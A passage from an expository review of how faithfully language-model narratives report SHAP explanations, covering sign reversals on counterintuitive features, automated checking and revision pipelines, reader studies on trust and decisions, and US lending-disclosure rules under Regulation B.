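The confusion matters most when a narrative gives advice. After a paragraph on how long loans increase the perceived risk of default, Claude told the borrower that the most effective step would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally close to 18 months instead of 48. The SHAP value isn't enough to support this advice, because it only compares the borrower with a baseline. A shorter loan for the same sum would also mean higher instalments, so testing the advice requires running the forest again with every affected entry changed.

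## Can a checking step keep the narrative faithful?

A sign reversal is easy to spot when the narrative is next to its SHAP table, so the obvious remedy is to compare the two before the applicant or student reads the text. Researchers have used a second language model as a grader and have tried repeated rounds of checking and revision. Others try to prevent the error with a clearer prompt, or have a program work out each feature's direction before the narrator writes. The best of these methods removed nearly all sign reversals on ordinary SHAP tables, but none of the studies used inverted tables, where reversals were most common.

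### Clearer prompts

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a tool that uses ChatGPT to explain SHAP plots. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused E[f(X)], the average prediction, with f(x), the prediction for the person in question, so the developers added a "guard prompt" that defines these symbols. Such definitions can prevent notation errors, but a model that reverses the surprising sign of a SHAP value may not be misreading the notation.

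A prompt can also state the direction of each feature's effect. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) gives the language model this direction as a separate item, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a number. Pratama and Tseng similarly put "increases risk" or "decreases risk" beside each contribution, but Phi-2 still reversed the sign for the loan applicant's business venture.

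Pratama and Tseng had also set phi-2 to choose the most probable token at every step, which makes its output repeatable, so it would make the same mistake every time. Larger models may well follow such a prompt more often, but this case shows that clear wording does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

### A language model as grader

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them. The grader received the SHAP values and the narrative, and scored the narrative 1 if it was accurate or 0 if it wasn't. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek says that a language model that makes a mistake when doing a task often won't make one when checking the result.

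With its first prompt, the grader regularly missed wrong directions when the feature values were correct. The researchers added an instruction about this and asked the grader to reason step by step. The grader then agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives, eight of which contained a wrong direction. But they had adjusted the prompt using the same 50 narratives, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower.

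The grader also marked a faithful narrative about a mushroom as inaccurate. The narrative stated, in line with the SHAP values, that having no odour and having broad gills both raised the predicted chance that the mushroom was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms, but caution seems a poor explanation for rejecting a narrative that gave reasons to think the mushroom was poisonous.

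The grader may instead have expected these features to make a mushroom safer. One of the sample narratives for the same data treats both as signs of lower risk. A single example can't show whether this was the cause, but if it was, a grader can make the problem worse by rejecting faithful narratives for reporting a counterintuitive influence.

Zytek and colleagues suggest showing users the ordinary SHAP graph when a narrative gets a low grade. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) instead sends rejected texts back for revision.

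### Extract, compare, revise

He and Martens adapted the extractor and rule-based comparison of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, so no language model has to decide whether a sign is believable. If the comparison finds an error, the narrator revises the text using feedback, and the check runs again.

They tested this on 100 predictions, 20 from each of five datasets (students, football matches, German loans, diabetes and stroke), with four features per narrative. To leave room for improvement, they started from the worst of four sets of drafts written by DeepSeek-V3-0324. Five language models each revised these drafts in a separate run: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each run, the same model did both the writing and the extraction.

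He and Martens compared five designs that differ in the feedback the narrator receives. The results for Claude are below. Drafting counts as the first of three rounds, so each narrative was revised at most twice. A narrative counts as unfaithful if it has at least one error in rank, sign or value.

| Design | Feedback to the narrator | Unfaithful narratives, by round | Sign accuracy, first to last round | Rank accuracy, first to last round |
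|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Which ranks, signs or values are wrong | 30, 6, 3 | 0.958 to 1.000 | 0.905 to 0.990 |
| Critic | How to correct them, summarised by a language model | 30, 13, 9 | 0.960 to 0.993 | 0.905 to 0.960 |
| Critic-Rule | How to correct them, written by fixed rules | 30, 10, 8 | 0.958 to 0.998 | 0.905 to 0.960 |
| Coherent | As in Critic, plus edits for smoother prose | 30, 20, 28 | 0.958 to 0.980 | 0.905 to 0.860 |
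| Coherent-Rule | As in Critic-Rule, plus edits for smoother prose | 30, 22, 25 | 0.958 to 0.985 | 0.905 to 0.878 |

In the Basic design, the number of wrong signs fell from 17 out of 400 to zero. The vaguest feedback could work best because Claude, the narrator, still had the SHAP table in its prompt and could look up the right answers. He and Martens also read the failed narratives and found that many of the failures in the two Critic designs were extraction mistakes. They concluded that these designs were really about as good as the Basic one.

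Weaker narrators needed more explicit corrections. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 narratives unfaithful with the Basic design and 5 with the Critic design. The figures were 21 and 8 for Mistral, and 23 and 13 for Llama.

He and Martens also had each model revise its own drafts, using the Critic-Rule design. This is closer to how an institution would use the method, and it reduced the number of wrong signs for every model:

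| Narrator | Wrong signs in its drafts (of 400) | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 13 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 29 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 6 |

The method also worked with eight features per narrative, though less well. Claude's rank accuracy rose from 0.750 to 0.939, and its sign accuracy from 0.959 to 0.993.

### What happened to the counterintuitive signs

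He and Martens sorted the unfaithful narratives by hand into five categories:

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Confusing faithfulness instruction | The feedback didn't give the correction, or asked for a change that the text didn't need |
| Extraction mistake | The extractor misread a narrative that was arguably faithful |
| Counterintuitive feature influence | The narrator followed common sense instead of a surprising SHAP value |
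| Misleading coherence instruction | An edit for smoother prose contradicted the SHAP table |
| Generation misalignment | The narrator made an error with no visible cause |

Some narratives fitted several categories, and He and Martens then chose the dominant one, so the counts are approximate.

The family-support sentence belongs to the third category, counterintuitive feature influence. With Claude, revision fixed the errors of this kind in the drafts. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one student's narrative still followed common sense after two revisions in both the Basic and the Critic design. The Critic result is surprising because the narrator in that design is supposed to receive instructions on which way to change a sign.

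In a further experiment, He and Martens allowed ten rounds with the Critic-Rule design. Across the five models, 27 narratives were still unfaithful at the end. He and Martens attributed 23 of these to extraction mistakes, 4 to confusing instructions, and none to a counterintuitive influence. Most models made nearly all their progress in the first two revisions, while Llama needed about six. The extra rounds may not fully explain why none of the remaining errors came from a counterintuitive influence, since the design also took its corrections from fixed rules rather than a language model's summary.

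So a narrator that reverses a surprising sign will usually restore it when told to. But He and Martens used ordinary SHAP tables, which contain few surprising signs. A narrator might restore the sign less often if the table showed goals harming a football team.

### Smoother prose, less faithful narratives

In the two Coherent designs, another agent edits for coherence, meaning how well the sentences fit together. It receives the narrative but not the SHAP table, so it can't check whether an awkward passage is a mistake or an accurate report of an awkward result.

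Most of the damage was to the order of the features. One loan narrative listed the checking account, which counted in the applicant's favour, then other instalment plans, which counted against, then length of employment, which counted in favour. The coherence agent proposed moving the instalment plans to the end to group the favourable features. That would read better, but the SHAP table ranks features by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, so at least two features would be in the wrong place.

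Across the five models and two Coherent designs, rank accuracy fell in nine of the ten runs and stayed the same in the other. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 0.897 to 0.748 in the Coherent design. Sign accuracy still improved in eight of the ten runs. The count of unfaithful narratives therefore overstates the coherence agent's harm, at least for an applicant who mainly wants to know what counted for and against them. A narrative could also group the features by direction and describe their importance in words.

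The risk of wrong signs is more serious. He and Martens report that the coherence agent may suggest reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense, although the example they print changes only the order. In both Coherent designs, Claude's runs on the stroke data had five wrong signs out of 80 at first, one after the first revision and three after the second. The rise fits their account, though random slips could also explain a change of two signs.

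Other edits helped. One narrative said that a patient's age of 29, though younger than average, had raised the predicted risk of diabetes. The coherence agent suggested adding the word "paradoxically", which keeps the direction of the effect and makes clear that the surprising result is not a typo. It also praised another narrative for acknowledging a counterintuitive result about family support. But the same agent also turned a guess about perfect attendance into a claim about the predictive model.

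Zytek and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave the narrator sample texts to imitate. With no samples, the grader marked every narrative as accurate. With five handwritten samples, the style improved, but the grader marked only 78% as accurate. Some of these failures were probably grading mistakes, because the grader tended to reject words like "larger" when it had no averages to compare with.

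Editing for style first and checking the signs last could avoid the conflict. In the Coherent designs, the narrator received both kinds of feedback at once, and nobody corrected the final text. Another option would be to show the coherence agent the SHAP table and forbid it to change the direction of any effect.

### When the extractor misreads the text

Many of the remaining errors in He and Martens came from vague wording. In a football narrative, one feature's effect was "slight" and the next was "minor", so an extractor could easily swap their ranks. In a student narrative, the features were in the right order, but the description of the fourth began with "most critically", so the extractor reasonably ranked it higher. The critic's feedback was to reorder sentences that were already in order and to change nothing else, so the narrator left the text unchanged.

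He and Martens had all five language models extract the entries and vote on them. With Claude and the Basic design, this left one unfaithful narrative instead of three. But voting can't help when most of the models extract an entry incorrectly. In 18 remaining extraction mistakes from Claude's runs, two of the five models were right in ten cases, one model was right in four, and none were right in the other four. Voting also tripled the cost of the Claude runs, though only to about six euro cents per narrative.

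These mistakes are false alarms, which waste a revision. A missed reversal is worse, because the narrative passes the check and counts as a success. He and Martens left missed errors out of their analysis because searching for them by hand was impractical. They relied on the earlier test with shuffled tables, which doesn't rule out missed reversals.

The hand check by Van den Bulck and colleagues found very few misread signs, but it covered mostly ordinary narratives. For a vague sentence such as "The lack of family support also played a part," the extractor has to enter a plus or a minus, and common sense suggests a minus. If the same language model wrote the sentence, it may well be biased towards a minus in both steps. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose an extractor from a different developer because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

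Pratama and Tseng propose three checks after the narrative is written. Every feature in it must come from the prompt, every direction must match the prompt, and the largest contribution must appear. Phi-2's narrative fails all three. Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no further language-model calls and take microseconds. That is realistic for finding a feature's name, but checking a direction means interpreting a sentence, which even five language models sometimes got wrong.

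### Fixing the direction before writing

A program can avoid this problem by writing the crucial sentence itself. It could fill in a template such as "Your [feature] [raised/lowered] your predicted chance of passing", choosing the verb from the sign in the SHAP table. The language model would then write only the text around it. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template whenever a narrative fails their checks. They also suggest restricting the words the language model can produce so that its text has to match the signs, but they haven't tested this.

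A template makes the sentence correct, but the surrounding text can still contradict it. The heading that presented two risk-lowering features as reasons for a stroke prediction would have reversed their signs even if a template had produced the sentences below it. If a language model later edits template sentences for style, the signs need checking again.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, measured how much it helps to work out the facts in advance. Their narratives describe how the importance of 30 features in a stock-return model changed over six months. Direction here means whether a feature's importance rose or fell, not the sign of its SHAP value, because they measured importance by the average absolute SHAP value.

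They gave Qwen3-32B the monthly figures, then added trends that a program had computed, and finally added a list of which features had overtaken others in importance:

| Information in the prompt | Claims that matched the evidence | Trends correct | Overtakings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Plus computed trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Plus computed overtakings | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

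Each kind of error nearly disappeared once the program supplied the answer. The later dip in correct trends may be an artefact of the scoring, because in a sample examined more closely, every supposed failure contained a statement of the change in a form that the trend score didn't count.

These scores cover a list of claims that Qwen wrote alongside each narrative, and the prose could have differed from that list. To check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read only the prose of 400 narratives. It recovered the right trend from 399, but rated the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation.

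The study gives good reason not to leave arithmetic to the narrator. It provides less evidence about counterintuitive signs, because a language model is unlikely to have a strong prior about whether a stock feature became more important in a given half-year. Phi-2 was given the direction of the venture loan's effect in words and still reversed it.

### What a faithful narrative can still get wrong

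A narrative that passes He and Martens's check agrees with the SHAP table on ranks, signs and values, but the reasons it gives can still be made up, as they were for the student with perfect attendance.

Kim and colleagues come closer to checking reasons. Their prompt gives each item of evidence an identifier and requires every factual claim to cite one, so the narrator would have nothing to cite for an invented reason. The narrator may decline to make a claim that no evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 gave the narratives about 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence, but their low score for interpretation suggests that they did so partly by explaining little. The rule also sometimes fails. When Kim and colleagues withheld the six-month figures, Qwen correctly declined to describe a trend only 84% of the time.

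The check also assumes the SHAP table is correct. If a programming error gave family support the wrong sign, a narrator that wrote the true direction would fail the check and get feedback in each round to change a correct sentence into a false one.

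## How do readers respond to reasons that clash with what they expect?

When a narrative faithfully reports a surprising sign, readers may distrust it, accept it without understanding it, or make up their own reason for it, as people did with randomly coloured words. When a narrative reverses the sign, the reader is often the last person who could notice. Experiments measure whether readers like an explanation, trust it, understand what the model did, and make better decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

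### Finding the features that will surprise people

Qu and colleagues' study of Amazon reviews is the most direct experiment on surprising features. In their data, the word "problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied buyers write phrases like "no more problems". "Minutes" predicts a positive review for a car product, which buyers install in minutes, but a negative one for a pet product, which may last only minutes.

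For each of five product categories, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 200,000 reviews and took the 200 words that counted most towards a positive review and the 200 that counted most towards a negative one. Asking people whether every word surprised them would have been slow, so the researchers used the language model BART to estimate how likely each word was to be positive in reviews of that kind of product. A word was probably counterintuitive if the classifier treated it as positive but BART's estimate was below 20%, or if the classifier treated it as negative but the estimate was above 80%. Estimates between these limits indicated no clear expectation.

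The researchers compared BART's probabilities with human judgements, collecting five judgements for each of 600 words. A "positive" answer scored 1, "not sure" scored 0.5, and "negative" scored 0, so a word with three positive answers, one unsure and one negative would average 0.7. These averages had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

A similar check could flag surprising rows in a SHAP table. A program would prompt a language model to predict whether each entry raises or lowers the output, without showing it the SHAP values, and compare the answer with the SHAP value's sign. The prompt would have to include the person's own value, since "no family support" and "family support" should get opposite answers. The check would also flag the "critical" credit history in the German data, but it wouldn't show what was at fault. Qu and colleagues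 tested their method only on words, and people may agree less about the effect of family support than about the word "terrible".

### What helps people understand a surprising feature

In the main part of the experiment, 300 participants each judged four words that BART had marked as surprising or unclear. They said whether the word pointed to a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because leaving out any of these words made the classifier significantly worse, but the participants didn't know this.

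There were six groups of 50. One group had no help. The others saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, 25 example reviews of each kind, common phrases containing the word, or the pie chart together with either the examples or the phrases. In the table, "better" means a statistically significant improvement over the group without help:

| Help given | Direction correct | Direction correct and word accepted as strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
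|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | Comparison group |
| Examples | No clear change | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear change (p = 0.056) | Better |
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Pie chart and examples | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Pie chart and phrases | Better | Better | Better |

People who saw the pie chart did well on the question of which way the word pointed, which isn't surprising because the chart almost shows the answer. They answered about as quickly as people without help. But they were no better at explaining why the word pointed that way, and they didn't rate the system as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that people shown only numbers may accept a feature superficially.

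Adding examples or phrases to the pie chart improved ratings for understanding, helpfulness, trust and ease of use. Before giving these ratings, participants saw the AI system's judgements next to their own. Participants with only the pie chart had agreed with the system more often than the group without help but didn't trust it more, so agreement alone doesn't seem to have produced trust. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

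The researchers conclude that a combination of tools works best, which fits the results, but they compared each group only with the group that had no help. The 50% score without help also suggests that the "counterintuitive" words were a mixture of misleading and merely ambiguous ones. If every word had clearly pointed the wrong way, people relying on intuition should have scored well below 50%. Every word really was good evidence, so the extra trust was deserved, but the experiment can't show whether the same tools would also have made people trust a bad feature.

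Examples also may not work as well for SHAP narratives. Readers can usually tell from a review why a word is a good or bad sign, as with "minutes" in "5 minutes to install". A school record contains only more entries, so looking at ten students who passed without family support would confirm the pattern but wouldn't show why they passed. The school also might not be allowed to share their records.

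Jiaming Qu later submitted a related paper, *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), which uses language models to describe the patterns behind surprising cues. For example, the word "Chicago" strongly predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. The descriptions produced by the paper's method predicted deception better than patterns drawn from the models' prior knowledge. This counts against letting a narrator explain a surprising cue from general knowledge.

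### What it means to find a narrative convincing

Martens and colleagues also ran the best-known surveys of how people respond to SHAP narratives. Members of the public found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases, and 92.4% of these respondents found them easy to interpret. Data scientists found them convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% of the data scientists said the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the narratives to do this for a general audience.

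However, the public saw only the person's data and the narrative, while the data scientists also saw the SHAP values. The public could therefore judge whether the narrative sounded right, but not whether it had the signs of the SHAP values right. In one example, the model predicted that a student would fail mathematics. The narrative said the student got no educational support from the family, "despite" the mother's higher education, which makes the missing support sound like part of the problem. If the SHAP value for family support had instead pointed towards passing, the respondents could not have known. The 93.2% measures plausibility, and reversing a sign to match common sense might well have raised it.

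A further survey tested understanding as well as liking. The 68 participants played a bank employee and answered each of four questions twice, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | With a narrative | With a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
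| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is so large that narratives probably help people who have never learned to read a SHAP plot. But each of the eight questions concerned a different loan applicant, so some applicants may have been easier to understand. The last row shows that a better understanding of the model's reasons need not lead people to agree with it. It doesn't measure how good people's decisions were, because the model can be wrong.

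None of the surveys included deliberately wrong narratives, but Martens and colleagues print one with an accidental error. It describes a loan applicant who rents as living in their own house, which a careful reader could catch by checking the data. The same narrative states that a record of duly repaid credits had a negative SHAP value, and adds that the AI "notes some risk" there. The narrator kept the surprising sign without inventing a detailed reason for it. The surveys had no question about what readers made of that sentence.

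### Would a reader notice a reversed sign?

Readers without the SHAP table have only their expectations to go on, and those are a poor guide to sign reversals. Suppose a narrator describes 1,000 signs, of which 900 are what people expect and 100 are surprising. It reverses 1% of the expected signs and 25% of the surprising ones. These figures are invented, but they are in the range of the rates found in 2024 for ordinary and inverted tables. The narratives would then contain:

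| How the statement sounds | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 891 | 25 | 2.7% |
| Surprising | 75 | 9 | 10.7% |

A reader would be right to be more suspicious of the surprising statements. But 25 of the 34 errors are in statements that sound normal, so a reader who double-checked only the surprising ones would miss those 25.

Knowing about AI may help. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, had 9 experts and 11 laypeople rate answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions. For each question, the raters saw one answer written from a fixed template and another written by a language model. They also saw the information behind the answers, and had instructions to treat anything that went beyond it as incorrect. These are the average ratings for factual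 correctness, from 1 to 5:

| Answers | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Based on SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Overall, experts rated the language model's answers as less accurate than the templates, while laypeople rated them as slightly more accurate. The laypeople's preference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), although the paper presents the result as a difference between the two groups. For answers based on SHAP, both groups rated the language model lower, but only the experts' difference was statistically significant.

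The raters also hardly agreed about factual correctness. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the experts scored 0.018 and the laypeople 0.036, even though Feustel and colleagues used only the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement among experts was higher for the SHAP answers, at 0.295, but still low. A technical fault had prevented some raters from seeing the SHAP graphs, so the researchers had to recruit others to supply the missing ratings.

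To make the SHAP graphs easier for laypeople, the system had flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes still read the graphs in its usual way, for example by treating blue bars as negative. Its errors on SHAP therefore came from an expectation about charts, not about loans or diabetes. Laypeople still preferred the language model's answers to the templates, including for SHAP. Participants praised the fluency and tone of such answers, so readers can like an explanation more even when they rate it as less accurate.

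A reader might also need to notice that the prediction itself is unreliable. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both wrote the narratives and judged them. No people took part, so the results only suggest how human readers might respond.

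In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs, making past consumption look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The narratives described the SHAP values for the resulting forecasts. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. They also accepted slightly more of the good forecasts when they had a narrative (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the narratives seem to have made them more likely to call any forecast reliable.

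This is almost the opposite of a sign reversal. Common sense would have helped, because heating normally raises winter consumption, but the narratives described the odd values as if they made sense. The narratives were faithful to the SHAP table, but that didn't keep the judges from being misled and may have reassured them.

### Do narratives lead to better decisions?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 predictions each, either about whether students would pass a course or about whether people earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

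The explanations had no significant effect on how often people were right (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed GPT-4o. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase, while the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, people with explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions.

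If people rely more on a system that is usually right, their accuracy should improve a little, even if their reliance increases equally for right and wrong predictions. Suppose GPT-4o is right in 70 of 100 cases, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, a net gain of 2 in 100. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small. The explanations may therefore have helped, but any benefit was small and came with more trust in wrong predictions.

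GPT-4o's explanations also differed from SHAP narratives. GPT-4o was justifying its own predictions, so there was no table of SHAP values and no sign to reverse. Its explanations always supported the prediction, whereas a SHAP narrative with a surprising sign often contains a reason that seems to point away from the prediction. Readers might follow such a narrative less.

The other experiments by Lukassen and colleagues do concern SHAP, though again with language models as judges. In one, the judges had to estimate how large the forecasting error was. All of them had the SHAP values and other figures. Some also got the narrative for that week, and others got a narrative written for a *different* week:

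| Narrative | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The researchers infer that adding a text raises confidence whatever it contains. The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The increase for the wrong week narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in an earlier experiment with the same task, adding the right narrative to the same figures didn't significantly increase confidence. The accuracy results are more consistent. Narratives didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the five experiments, though in some the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit.

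In one experiment, judges had to say how the prediction would change if the three most influential features changed, which an applicant might want to know. They got the direction right in 53.3% of cases with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with a narrative as well, a difference that could be due to chance. These judges could already read the numbers, so they had less need for a narrative than the bank survey's participants, most of whom had struggled to summarise a SHAP plot.

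*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues that research on narratives often lacks convincing evidence that the narratives help people detect AI errors. It proposes using language models as devil's advocates against AI explanations.

### Does a surprising reason cost trust?

Qu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations that seemed wrong made people trust a model less. But in one study, people ignored highlighted sentences when they couldn't see why the sentences mattered, and in another, pathologists who disagreed with an AI system's examples became confused and began to doubt themselves. Self-doubt may be the worst of these reactions for a student reading a narrative, who might accept a false claim about their own life because they think the computer is more likely to be right.

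*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked participants to think aloud while they made decisions with an AI system. Explanations that listed important features didn't improve their decisions and led them to rely too much on wrong predictions. Explanations that showed similar cases reduced this overreliance, and people using them did better than people or the AI system alone. Like the review experiment, this suggests that examples give readers something to test their expectations against. But the study compares types of explanation, so it doesn't show how much trust readers lose when a reason is surprising rather than expected.

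The experiments on narratives don't show this either, because none of them explained the same prediction to one group with a reason that matched common sense and to another with a reason that contradicted it. Comparing how much readers trusted the two reasons would not be enough. In the invented example of 1,000 signs, surprising statements were wrong about four times as often as expected ones, so a reader who trusted them less would be sensible. To show that expectations mislead readers, an experiment would have to include true and false reasons of both kinds, and check whether people reject true surprising reasons more often than false ones that match common sense.

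## Does the law require the reason the model actually used?

Readers can rarely tell when an explanation has reversed the sign of a SHAP value, so they depend on the lender or school to give them the right reasons. US law requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even if those reasons would puzzle the applicant. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of the procedure that a company actually applied to their data. Neither set of rules mentions SHAP, so applying them to a written explanation of SHAP values takes some inference.

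The German applicant in Van den Bulck and colleagues' paper wanted a 48-month loan. The loan's length and a low checking account balance raised the predicted risk, while the "critical" credit history lowered it. To compare the rules, suppose that a lender today refused the same application, and a weaker narrator than Claude wrote that the credit history was a main reason for the refusal.

### What American lenders must disclose

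In the United States, Regulation B governs what lenders tell the people they refuse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers it, and the notice rules are in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must either state its specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The statement must give the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

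The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, has more detailed rules for credit scoring. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose "the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant may not see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness.

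If a feature that sounds good, such as a record of repaid loans, was a principal reason for the decision against the applicant, the lender still has to list it. A narrator that presented the feature as a strength to match common sense would hide a reason the law requires the lender to disclose.

The invented narrative makes the opposite mistake by listing a favourable feature as a reason for refusal. The regulation doesn't address this directly, but it seems safe to infer that a factor that lowered the predicted risk can't have been a principal reason for refusing the loan. The lender might reply that the model did score the credit history, and that the interpretation doesn't require a notice to describe "how or why" a factor hurt the applicant. A notice can just list "length of residence", for example. But that exemption is for factors that did hurt the applicant.

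The exemption also means that a narrator cannot cite American law as an excuse for rationalisation. A lender can meet its duty by naming the loan's length and the checking account as its reasons, without theorising about what a low balance reveals about a borrower.

### Which SHAP values count as principal reasons?

Regulation B doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons. Its official interpretation describes two acceptable methods. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

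For a simple scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, both methods are close relatives of SHAP. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 15 | 30 | −15 | 27 | −12 |
| Checking account | 20 | 32 | −12 | 25 | −5 |
| Credit history | 45 | 40 | +5 | 49 | −4 |
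| Total | 80 | 102 | −22 | 101 | −21 |

The differences equal the marginal SHAP values that the scorecard would produce with each group as the baseline. Loan length is the main reason either way, but the credit history is a strength compared with all applicants and a slight weakness compared with those who just passed. A lender could therefore defend naming credit history as a minor reason if its baseline was the applicants who just passed, but not if its baseline was all applicants and the narrator then reversed the sign.

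Comparing applicants with those who just passed also helps when every SHAP value is favourable but the lender still refuses. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%, the lender refuses anyone at 25% or above, and one applicant has a predicted risk of 27%. With the average as the baseline, the applicant's SHAP values add up to −3 percentage points, and possibly none of them counts against the applicant. If those who just passed have an average predicted risk of 24%, the SHAP values against that baseline add up to +3 points by local accuracy, so at least one feature must have raised the risk. This also holds for a random forest. The narrator could then truthfully report that feature as a reason for the refusal.

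It is less clear that SHAP meets the "substantially similar" test for a forest, which has no separate score for each factor. Interactions between features and the choice of output scale can change a SHAP value's sign even when the calculation is correct. So a lender can't assume that the top feature in a SHAP table is a principal reason in the legal sense, and the official interpretation provides no way to check.

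The usual way to shorten the table is to keep the largest SHAP values regardless of sign. This suits a general explanation of the prediction, but for the German applicant it included a favourable feature. For a notice under Regulation B, the lender should drop the favourable features before choosing the largest values. Otherwise, a feature that counted against the applicant may not reach the narrator. Under the interpretation, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

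SHAP can also explain the wrong step of the decision. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a past bankruptcy, whatever the model predicts. The interpretation requires them to disclose that specific factor. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review. In both cases, a narrative that described the model's SHAP values perfectly would give the wrong reasons.

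### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once had more specific guidance about algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. In a footnote that came close to addressing SHAP, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

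A second circular, from 2023, covered lenders that pick reasons from the regulation's sample form. The text reproduced by Compliance Alliance notes that applicants may not expect some of the data in an algorithm to matter. It quotes the "actual reasons" passage from the official interpretation to support the duty to disclose such reasons. The CFPB's announcement added that lenders must give the specific reasons even if applicants would be "surprised, upset, or angered" to learn them. A lender that chooses the closest item on a checklist doesn't comply if that item fails to reflect the actual reason. Reversing a sign in the explanation similarly replaces the true reason with a familiar one.

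The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The notice describes the guidance as non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the CFPB does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance.

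The duty to disclose the actual reasons remained in force after the withdrawal because it comes from Regulation B and its official interpretation, neither of which was withdrawn. The National Consumer Law Center explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court (NCLC, 2025). But the CFPB announced in the withdrawal notice that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, so applicants may have to rely more on the courts and other regulators.

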